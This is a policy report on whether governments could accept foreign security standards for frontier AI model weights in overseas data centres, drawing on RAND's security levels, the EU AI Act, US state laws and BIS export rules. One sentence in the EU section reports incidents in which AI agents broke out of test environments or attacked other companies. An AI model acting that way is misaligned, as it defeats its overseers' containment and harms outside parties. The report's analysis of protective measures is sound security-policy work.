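# Recognising foreign security standards for AI model weights held in overseas data centres

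## What does it mean to recognise another country's security as equivalent?

A government recognises another country's security as equivalent when it decides that the other country's measures, though different from its own, give at least the same protection. Governments make such decisions about food, manufactured goods, personal data and nuclear exports. Here, the decision concerns the protection of the most advanced AI systems' model weights, and the chips that run them, in data centres abroad. A government that fears theft from such a data centre has roughly three options: inspect the building, require its own security standard there, or accept the protection that the other country already provides.

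The last option is probably the cheapest, but it requires the most trust. No government appears to have a general procedure for it for model weights, so anyone assessing it has to draw heavily on other fields.

### Model weights

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model.

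Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Those models are now old, but what matters is the gap between the two costs. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training. He still needs some chips and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which RAND thinks he might infer from the weights. He can then use the model without the developer's restrictions and without anyone monitoring him.

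No one can recover a stolen copy of a model's weights. Copying a file, unlike stealing a server, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treated theft of weights as a graver risk than diversion of chips because a thief can duplicate the weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

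There is some good news for the defender. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, which makes a copy in transit easier to spot or block. They are also discrete files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with research know-how, which is scattered over documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas an organisation can gather its weights on a few well-guarded servers. It therefore makes sense to ask how secure a particular building is. (The question does not arise for models whose developers publish the weights for all to download, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.)

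Storing model weights abroad can give nearby users faster answers. Large data centres also need a lot of electricity, which another country may be able to supply sooner. Some customers, such as a foreign ministry or a bank, may want their data to stay in their own country, so the model has to run there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, accepted in 2025 that American developers might need to store models overseas to serve approved foreign customers well. It also noted that people can use a model over the internet without the weights being moved. Storage abroad is therefore partly a choice, and a government that distrusts every method of protecting a foreign site can still tell developers to keep the weights at home and accept slower or less attractive service.

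### The parties

Four parties matter in most cases. The developer trains the model and owns the weights. The data-centre operator, which may be the same company, runs the building and the machines. The host country is where the data centre stands, and its law applies on site. The recognising government, usually the developer's own, decides whether protection in the host country is good enough.

The host country's police and courts help to protect the weights from thieves. But the same state can send officers into the data centre or order the operator to hand something over, and its intelligence service may want the weights. This risk is lower when the two governments are friendly, but it doesn't disappear. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2025 that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the recipient is an approved company in an allied country with robust export controls.

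An engineer in a third country who can log in to the servers may be a greater danger than anyone in the data centre. Kim argues in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that whether AI technology has been transferred depends less on where the servers are than on who can access which computing resources and data, and with what permissions. He is writing mainly about access to computing power, but the point also applies to weights. A judgement about a country's security is of little use if it leaves out people who work on the servers from abroad.

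### Three ways to secure a foreign site

Inspection is the most direct way to check whether a foreign data centre's security is equivalent. The recognising government sends its own experts to the data centre to examine the locks, networks, staff records and logs. The host country has to let them in, and the operator has to open rooms that may also hold other customers' data.

Under the second course, the recognising government writes the standard and a third-party assessor, an accredited private body, tests facilities against it. One such American standard is FedRAMP High, the strictest US federal baseline for unclassified cloud services. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This course can conflict with the host country's law. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026),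 by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that companies may face conflicting national laws that they cannot feasibly all obey, and gives the example of customers in China who may be unable even to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them.

The third course is equivalence, in which the recognising government studies the host country's rules and enforcement and finds that they give at least the same protection as its own measures. The finding may cover one facility or one type of facility. It may also be a country-wide finding, which covers all the relevant facilities in the host country, as in nuclear export law. A country-wide finding will often rest on a written assurance, the host government's formal promise that protection meets a named standard. A treaty or agreement may also give the recognising government a consultation right, which lets it raise doubts about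 protection and receive an answer, but not necessarily visit the site.

| | Inspect each site | Require the home standard | Accept foreign protection as equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Falls mainly on the recognising government and grows with every site | Falls mainly on the operator, again site by site | One large study for each host country, then the work of keeping it current |
| Intrusion | High, since foreign officials enter the building | Moderate, since a private assessor enters and foreign rules apply beside local law | Low, since local authorities do the checking |
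| What it can miss | Changes between visits, and secret orders from the host state | Threats that the standard leaves out, and leniency by an assessor whom the operator pays | A weak site in a well-run country, and theft by the host state itself |

Suppose a developer keeps weights in forty data centres spread over five countries. Inspecting each centre every year takes forty visits by people with rare skills. Recognising each country's security as equivalent takes only five findings, but one wrong finding exposes every site in that country at once.

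A signed promise from the operator is not a fourth way. Morgan Lewis warns exporters against taking "false comfort" in standard contract clauses and self-certification, since recent enforcement cases show that these documents cannot outweigh other signs of a violation. The advice is for companies that sell or use chips, but a government has no better reason to rely on the operator's signature alone.

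### Equivalence and three ideas close to it

The TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), a paper on trade in goods by a transatlantic group of consumer organisations, distinguishes between "equivalence", "mutual recognition" and "harmonisation", which people often use interchangeably. Harmonisation turns two differing standards into one. Equivalence leaves both standards intact and treats them as the same because, in theory, they produce the same or similar results. Somebody still has to show that the results match.

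Mutual recognition is an agreement between governments to accept each other's certificates or assessments. The agreement can rest on harmonised rules, equivalent rules, or the importing side's own rules. Accepting a country's assessments is therefore a separate decision from accepting its security standard as equivalent. For example, the United States could let an assessor in the host country certify a data centre against FedRAMP High, and accept the certificate without judging the host country's own standard. It could also find that standard equivalent but still require American assessors to do the testing.

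Harmonised standards would remove much of the problem, since both countries would apply the same text. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on product rules, members are to help write international standards with that aim. But agreement on a single text may be slow, and it is not always desirable. Japan's trade ministry, METI, has argued that international unification of standards is in some respects not necessarily fair or rational. It also recognised that arbitrary national standards, with no mechanism to harmonise them, can needlessly obstruct business. Even if both countries adopt the same text, they may not both enforce it.

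Trusting a particular company is different from recognising a country's security as equivalent. A government can examine one firm, approve it, and let it receive sensitive goods on easier terms. American export law has such a status, the "validated end user", which the Bureau of Industry and Security extended to data centres in 2024. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) on chip exports to China likewise requires the recipient to have shown "sufficient security procedures". Vetting a company this way can establish that it is careful, but not what the host country's police may do on its premises or whether other local firms are secure.

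### Same controls or same result

The hardest part of an equivalence decision is settling what has to match. It could be the controls, meaning the locks, procedures and checks that a standard lists, or the result, meaning how well the model weights withstand an attack. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) makes a similar distinction between descriptive standards, which fix characteristics such as size and weight, and performance-based ones.

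Suppose the danger at a data centre is that a single dishonest technician will steal the weights. The home standard requires two approved employees in the server room whenever anyone works on the machines. The host country lets a technician work alone, but the drives hold only encrypted data, and two officers in another building must both release the key before anyone can read the data.

A reviewer who follows the home country's checklist will fail a foreign site for a missing control, even if a technician who took the site's drives would be unable to read them. If the reviewer judges the result instead, the site may be just as secure. That depends on whether the technician can read the weights from the memory of a machine running the model, where they are ordinarily held in readable form.

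The opposite mistake is to recognise a standard whose controls are identical but whose protection is much worse. This could happen if the host country copied the two-person rule word for word, but both employees took their orders from an intelligence agency that wanted the weights.

The result is therefore the better test, but it can't be applied until somebody specifies the attacker. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of weights by the strength of the attacker that a site must withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the same approach to research know-how, asking what an organisation would probably need to secure a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. They call their scheme descriptive rather than prescriptive, and leave others to decide which level is worth the expense. A recognising government would have to choose a level before it could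 compare another country's security with its own.

Trade law also tends to judge foreign rules by their results. Article 2.7 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules that differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those rules "adequately fulfil the objectives" of their own. The importing country decides whether the rules do so, and it has a duty only to consider accepting them. "Adequately" is also a weaker standard than equivalence as used here, which means at least the same protection. The difference may be trivial for a toaster, but it could be decisive for model weights that a foreign intelligence service would spend heavily to obtain.

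### What AI law covers so far

The law that deals specifically with AI is mostly about chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on data centres that rent out computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule's duties reach operators outside the United States, including ones that had no part in importing the chips, but says it is unclear whether the Bureau has the statutory authority for all of this. The rule covers who may use the machines and provides no way to judge whether a host country guards model weights well enough.

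A 2025 American export rule covered model weights, but the government never enforced it and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Security conditions on chip exports remain in individual licences and in deals with particular governments. These AI-specific terms show what a government has thought worth demanding, but they are far from a general test of equivalence.

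The remaining questions have to be answered by comparison with other fields. Nuclear, trade, classified-information and data-protection law offer some guidance on how to assess a whole country's protection, what an assurance should contain and when to withdraw recognition. The comparison with trade is weakest on correcting mistakes. If a government wrongly accepts another country's food inspections, it can stop the next shipment and recall the last one. If it wrongly accepts another country's protection of model weights, it can quickly withdraw recognition, but this does not recover weights that have already been stolen.

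## What protection would a foreign standard have to match?

Most governments have not yet decided how much protection model weights need, so they have little to compare a foreign standard with. The best-known scale of protection levels comes from a research organisation, and the laws that mention weight security mostly let developers choose the level.

### RAND's five levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing employees and military takeover. With the experts' help, it estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, each of which corresponds to a security level.

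| Level | Attacker that the site should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, encryption keys in a managed system, guards, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that restricts copying, joint approval of sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
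| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, specialised hardware for external connections, FedRAMP High, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight independent layers |

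The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL4 must also meet all the requirements of SL1 to SL3. The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the weights. Leading states can mount SL4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets.

SL2 would be a poor choice for a data centre abroad because it does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. The insiders at a foreign site will include local technicians whom the developer may hardly know.

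SL4 takes advantage of the size of the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief who controlled every one of those machines would still need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying, during which somebody might notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

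In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not possible. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community. Even SL4 was not fully available. One of its important measures is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor. This would stop a technician from reading the weights out of a running machine's memory. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that it would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

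Chips have improved since then, but not enough for a site where the host state might steal the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, reports that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor. It adds that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. The chips are therefore a weak defence against a host state whose officers can enter the building and tamper with them.

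The draft describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. To withstand this, the task force wants the weights kept in "weight enclaves", on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave sits in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there.

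A network with no outside connections would defeat much of the purpose of storing weights abroad, since nearby customers could not reach the model over the internet. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, says it is an open question whether developers could keep serving models at SL5 at all. For weights that serve foreign customers, SL4 is therefore probably the highest level a government could sensibly demand for now. Even SL4 is ambitious. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

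In most of its analysis, RAND assumes that the state attacker is foreign and works in secret. In countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations, it expects organisations to have a "significantly harder time" than its discussion implies. The same security measures can therefore meet SL4 in one host country but fall short of it in another.

The lists of measures are also of limited use as a checklist. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent reviewers could therefore visit the same foreign site and disagree about whether it meets SL4.

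RAND says more firmly that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one open route. An encryption key that requires two officers might therefore replace the two-person rule in the server room, but a better firewall could not.

### The levels that developers meet

Developers' own security is an obvious benchmark for a foreign site, but they publish little about it. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

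Other outside estimates fall in the same range. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blogger critical of the companies finds Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible, though the company does not justify it. The blogger also guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. No independent assessor appears to have published a rating of any developer on RAND's scale, so these estimates are only informed guesses.

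That 2026 post also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April. An unauthorised group used access granted to an outside contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but contractors' accounts clearly need checking too.

Companies say more about the security they think a model should have. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that 11 of them cover weight security. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is probably the most specific, because it ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do.

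Google recommends "Security Level 2+" (SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers) for a model that would help people of modest means build chemical or biological weapons. It reasons that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams improving AI. Google thinks the whole field should apply these levels as minimums, but it has not claimed to meet them all. It adopts RAND's goals but not RAND's lists of measures.

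Google's policy lets it judge security below these levels adequate if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If a government copied this clause into an equivalence test, the developer with the weakest security would set the standard for everyone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, objects that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

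In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, Anthropic is more candid about the gap between the security it considers desirable and what it will promise. It commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. It thinks the whole industry would need security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could stand in for the scarce experts who design novel chemical and biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, but it says it can't commit to this on its own. By April 2026 it had launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects. The blogger who assessed OpenAI's security complains that Anthropic added an exclusion concerning insiders to the ASL-3 standard just before the company had to meet it.

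If a recognising government asks foreign sites to match the security developers have at home, it will get something like SL3, which RAND does not design to stop intelligence agencies. Asking for SL4 would demand more abroad than at home. A good argument for doing so is that the host state might also try to steal the weights, and the recognising government has less power to investigate there. But the host country may reasonably ask why its data centres should meet a standard that the developer's own do not.

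A government might require less protection from a foreign standard if it trusts the host state. Anthropic argues that developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and that those inside it need not treat one another as threats to their weights. By analogy, a recognising government might drop a trusted host state from its list of attackers, though this would be a large concession.

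### Duties under European and American law

The European Union's law is the most demanding. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such a risk if training the model used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The act applies to any company that places such a model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere, and Article 55 has no exception for infrastructure outside the Union. The security duty therefore covers weights held in Texas or Abu Dhabi if the developer sells the model in Europe, but it probably doesn't cover a model that nobody offers there.

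The act does not define "adequate", but a code of practice fills some of the gap. Arab 48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says that independent experts drew up the code, published in July 2025, and that signing it is voluntary and does not replace the law. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

Under the code's security chapter, a developer states which attackers its protection should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to the range SL3 covers. The developer must include intelligence agencies only if it expects them to attack. The chapter covers encryption of the weights, vetting of staff and physical access to data centres. A developer may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. This is equivalence between individual measures,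 and the developer is the first to judge it.

A developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the act, but following a foreign national standard creates no such presumption. A developer that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code has to show the Commission that its own means of complying are adequate. It could offer a certificate under an American or Japanese standard as evidence, but the certificate would have no automatic effect. The act allows assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the Union to examine "high-risk" AI systems. This provision covers products such as medical or recruitment software and does not extend to accepting foreign standards.

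The European Commission checks compliance with these duties, but it gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. Before then, European officials depended on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to one model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to any access. Journalists also asked how the Commission would protect such access, since a thief could use a regulator's connection to reach the model. A spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. A government that recognises a foreign standard and inspects overseas sites would also have to protect its access from thieves.

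In late August 2026 the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about their safety and security measures. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which carries an interview with the EU's digital commissioner, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and reports that several Chinese firms also received binding requests. So the Commission uses its powers on companies whose data centres may be far from Europe. Inadequate security can cost a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

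The requests are not findings of breach, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The incidents behind them involved AI agents that had broken out of test environments or attacked other companies, so the answers may reveal more about containment than about theft of weights. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models. Those tests would show what a model can do, but not who can get into the server room.

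California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promises modest protection and provides it has complied.

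SB 53 doesn't distinguish between weights in California and weights elsewhere. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official routinely inspects the sites. Developers must report theft of weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft from a foreign data centre, probably the case that worries governments most, might never be reported. Signatories to the European code, by contrast, report theft of weights within five days of learning of it.

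Developers covered by SB 53 must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so a developer can choose to include a foreign standard in its framework. The law's closest provision to recognising equivalence covers incident reports. It lets the state accept federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, but the law has no similar provision for another country's rules.

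New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian model and takes effect in January 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and again the location of the weights does not decide whether the act applies. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. The act has no procedure for recognising a foreign security standard either.

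All three laws apply to weights held abroad by regulating the developer, and none requires any commitment from the host country. If a local operator refuses to show the developer its staff records, or the host state orders the operator to keep a search secret, the European Commission can fine the developer but has little power over the operator or the host state.

### Is there an international yardstick?

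An international standard would save each government from inventing its own test and give host countries a definite requirement to meet. There are four plausible candidates. To be useful for model weights, a standard should require more protection for more dangerous models, describe the attacker it is meant to stop, cover buildings and staff as well as software, and allow an outsider to check compliance.

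| | More protection for more sensitive models | Describes the attacker | Covers buildings and staff | Suitable for audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Each organisation decides | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, one baseline | No, only types of attack | Staff training, little on buildings | Partly |
| 2023 guidelines for secure AI development | No | No, only types of attack | Very little | No |
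| NIST's AI control overlays | Possibly, but still in draft | No | Yes, through SP 800-53 | Yes, when finished |

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is the most widely used of the four. An organisation assesses its own risks and selects controls to deal with them. An annex lists 93 controls, including physical and staff controls. Accredited certifiers audit organisations against the standard, and their certificates are already widely accepted across borders.

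Two certified data centres may have planned for different attackers, one for burglars and the other for a foreign intelligence service. Each organisation also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A certificate is therefore useful evidence that an organisation manages security in an orderly way, but it does not show that the weights would be safe from the attacks that SL3 or SL4 is meant to stop.

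ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in 2026 as a security baseline for AI systems. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal and cover dangers that older standards leave out, such as attackers poisoning a model's training data. Much of the text sets definite requirements that an assessor could check. But it applies the same baseline to every AI system, from a shop's chatbot to a model that could help design a biological weapon, and it has little on walls, guards or the vetting of technicians.

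The 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* have the broadest official backing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work, and agencies from 16 other countries, none of them Gulf states, endorsed the guidelines. They advise developers to protect models from attackers who steal the weights directly or try to reconstruct a model by querying it. The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary and too general to audit.

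The American candidate has the most detailed foundations. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which had "AI" in its title until October 2026, will adapt the controls of SP 800-53 to AI and names model weights among the components to protect. SP 800-53 already has controls for physical access and personnel, along with procedures for assessing them. But the project page so far lists a concept paper and one annotated outline, with no finished overlay.

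The outline also starts from a fairly low level. NIST (2026) assumes that the AI system is of "moderate" impact, which in the US federal scheme means that a breach would do serious harm. The scheme reserves "high" for severe or catastrophic harm, which seems to describe the loss of a frontier model better. However, this outline covers predictive AI, and a separate overlay for AI developers is still to come. Even the high baseline would not be enough for RAND's SL4, which includes many measures besides compliance with FedRAMP High.

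The International Atomic Energy Agency's guideline INFCIRC/225 sorts nuclear material into categories and recommends stricter protection for the more dangerous ones. None of the four does this for model weights, though together they contain the parts of such a system. Google and Anthropic sort models by what they can do, RAND has a scale of attackers, and SP 800-53 has controls that an outsider can check.

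The SL5 draft combines more of these than any of the four official documents. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker, set requirements for buildings and staff, and write their controls as additions to SP 800-53. But the draft covers only the highest level, it comes from a task force with American origins, and no government has endorsed it. It also makes the company's own chief security officer or site manager responsible for accrediting the facility, whereas a recognising government would surely want somebody independent. The group is unsure whether private vetting of staff can be good enough at this level or whether governments have to take part. In an overseas data centre, that would presumably mean the host government, which may be one of the parties the vetting is meant to guard against.

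A government that wants to recognise foreign protection before anyone writes a graded guideline will have to put together its own standard. The most defensible option available is probably to require at least SL3, and SL4 for models whose theft could be catastrophic, while treating the host state as a possible attacker and taking the controls from a catalogue such as SP 800-53. The government should publish the standard. Otherwise, a host country won't know what it has to match and will suspect that recognition really depends on how friendly the two governments are.

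## Did United States export rules accept foreign security standards for AI data centres?

The United States did not accept foreign security standards in place of the detailed conditions it published in January 2025 for protecting model weights abroad. Some countries and companies got easier treatment because the US government trusted them, but the security conditions were American and a US office approved the assessors. The government abandoned the conditions before any data centre had to meet them, and the rule that replaced them in November 2026 is mostly about who rents the chips.

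### Approved data centres in 2024

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. American exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to many countries. BIS reasoned in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* that a data centre in some of those countries could still be a "highly trusted" place for chips if its operator took certain security measures. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, once a data centre met the programme's requirements, exporters could ship to it under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences.

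Better security therefore made trade easier for a company, but not for its host country. The approval applied to chips, and BIS did not add an export control on model weights until January 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced a week before it left office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The same requirement applied to the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

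The rule then relaxed this requirement for countries the United States trusted. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, to which exporters could send chips without individual approval. Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, faced the strictest treatment. Most of the world, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between.

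BIS also split the validated end-user programme in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in Macau and the embargoed countries, could apply for "national" status, which covered particular locations up to a set amount of computing power.

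One company often owns the chips in a data centre while another owns the building or guards it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) told the owner of the chips to apply. If the owner could not vouch for everything, it had to name the other companies involved and might have to obtain written promises from them. Such promises from companies are different from a host government's written assurance.

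### The security conditions

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an annex to the export regulations, lists the conditions for both kinds of status. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 contain most of the on-site security requirements. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with them, eight months longer than for most of the rule.

Paragraph 14 required a company's data centres to comply with NIST SP 800-53 in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, and to add nine more controls from the same catalogue. The company had to treat advanced model weights as "high" impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This was stricter than the "moderate" impact NIST has since assumed in its first AI overlay outline.

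A third-party assessor had to attest every year that the data centres complied. The assessor needed recognition from the office that runs FedRAMP and had to have already certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP High. The paragraph did not require the assessor to be an American firm, but accreditation by a host country did not count towards these requirements.

The same paragraph barred windows in the server core and required the site to have either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. The site also had to follow three sections of an American military building code. A company needed ways to detect tampering with its machines and a procedure to prevent the seizure of chips.

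Paragraph 15 required companies to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface that gave access to the weights, with stricter rules where a thief could extract the weights within six months. Companies also had to follow advice from the National Security Agency and security goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, both American bodies.

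Under paragraph 18, the company had to vet anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. It should reject people on American sanctions lists and anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. A technician who had worked for a private Chinese firm could still get the job after additional vetting. The company also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

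These requirements overlap with parts of RAND's SL4. But RAND wants the limits on outgoing data built into hardware, while Supplement No. 10 let the company choose the method. SL4 also includes many measures that the supplement lacks. A site that fully complied with the supplement would probably have fallen between SL3 and SL4.

The supplement's greatest weakness was that it did little to protect weights from the host state. The staff checks and ownership rules screened for links to China and other embargoed countries, so a former officer of the host country's intelligence service could have passed the staff checks if he was not on a sanctions list. Paragraph 14 required a threat analysis, which might have led a careful operator to consider the host state. But the only measure that obviously applied to the host state was the procedure against seizing chips, and an official could copy weights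 without seizing any chips.

BIS could also audit records and facilities under paragraph 11, so the United States had combined its own standard with a right to inspect. The reporting duties were weaker. A company had 30 days to report chips lost or stolen in transit, but the supplement set no deadline for reporting stolen weights. The company had to tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement, but a skilled enough thief could steal weights from a site that met them all.

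### Which conditions applied in allied countries?

Paragraph 8 limited where a company with validated end-user status could store the weights of a controlled model.

| Location of the facility | Who had to own or operate it | Security conditions in paragraph 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or one of the 18 allies | Paragraph 8 set no condition | None, on the most natural reading |
| Macau or a country under an American arms embargo | Not applicable, since companies could not store weights there | Not applicable |
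| Any other country | A company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in the United States or an allied country | Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |

The security conditions probably did not apply to facilities in allied countries. They come directly after the ownership condition, which refers to "such facilities", most naturally the ones outside the allied countries just mentioned. On this reading, a facility in Germany qualified under paragraph 8 because it was in Germany. However, the sentence that sets out these conditions is long and badly punctuated, and a lawyer could argue that the security conditions cover allied countries too.

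American security conditions could still apply in Germany. Paragraph 14 applied to the data centres of every company with validated end-user (VEU) status, and its building requirements covered "all VEU data centers", with no exception for allies. Paragraph 12 allowed companies from allied countries to hold the status only if they met the supplement's security requirements. An American cloud company with universal status would therefore have had to run its own data centre in Frankfurt to the FedRAMP High standard.

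A German company next door might not have needed the status, since exporters could send chips to Germany without it. The American company could then have stored weights in its neighbour's data centre, where paragraph 8 would have required no particular level of security, even though the same weights would have had strict protection in the American company's own data centre.

BIS may not have intended this. Paragraph 1 calls for a credible plan from each applicant to meet its obligations in countries outside the allied group, which suggests that BIS was mainly worried about those countries. BIS might have enforced paragraph 14 leniently in Frankfurt, but it never had the chance to enforce that paragraph.

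### Was there any route for a foreign standard?

The United States seems to have trusted certain countries and the companies headquartered in them, and elsewhere to have applied its own standard and used its own assessors. Three parts of the rule might count against this reading, because each gave some weight to a foreign government or its commitments.

The list of 18 allies is hard to explain as a country-wide finding, based on AI security laws, that their protection was good enough. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list and 17 were not, although all of them have the same AI Act, with the same duty to secure the most capable models. BIS may have had other good reasons for its choices, such as how well each country stops smuggling, but a finding about smuggling does not show that anyone guards the weights.

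The government-to-government arrangement in paragraph 12 was another possible way to recognise a foreign standard. A company could get national status only if its government had such an arrangement with the United States. The supplement did not specify what the arrangement should contain, so the two governments could perhaps have written a foreign standard into it. But on the text as published, the arrangement was an extra condition, and the company still had to meet the supplement's own standards, including FedRAMP High. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the national status of companies from the partner country and stop companies with universal status from operating there.

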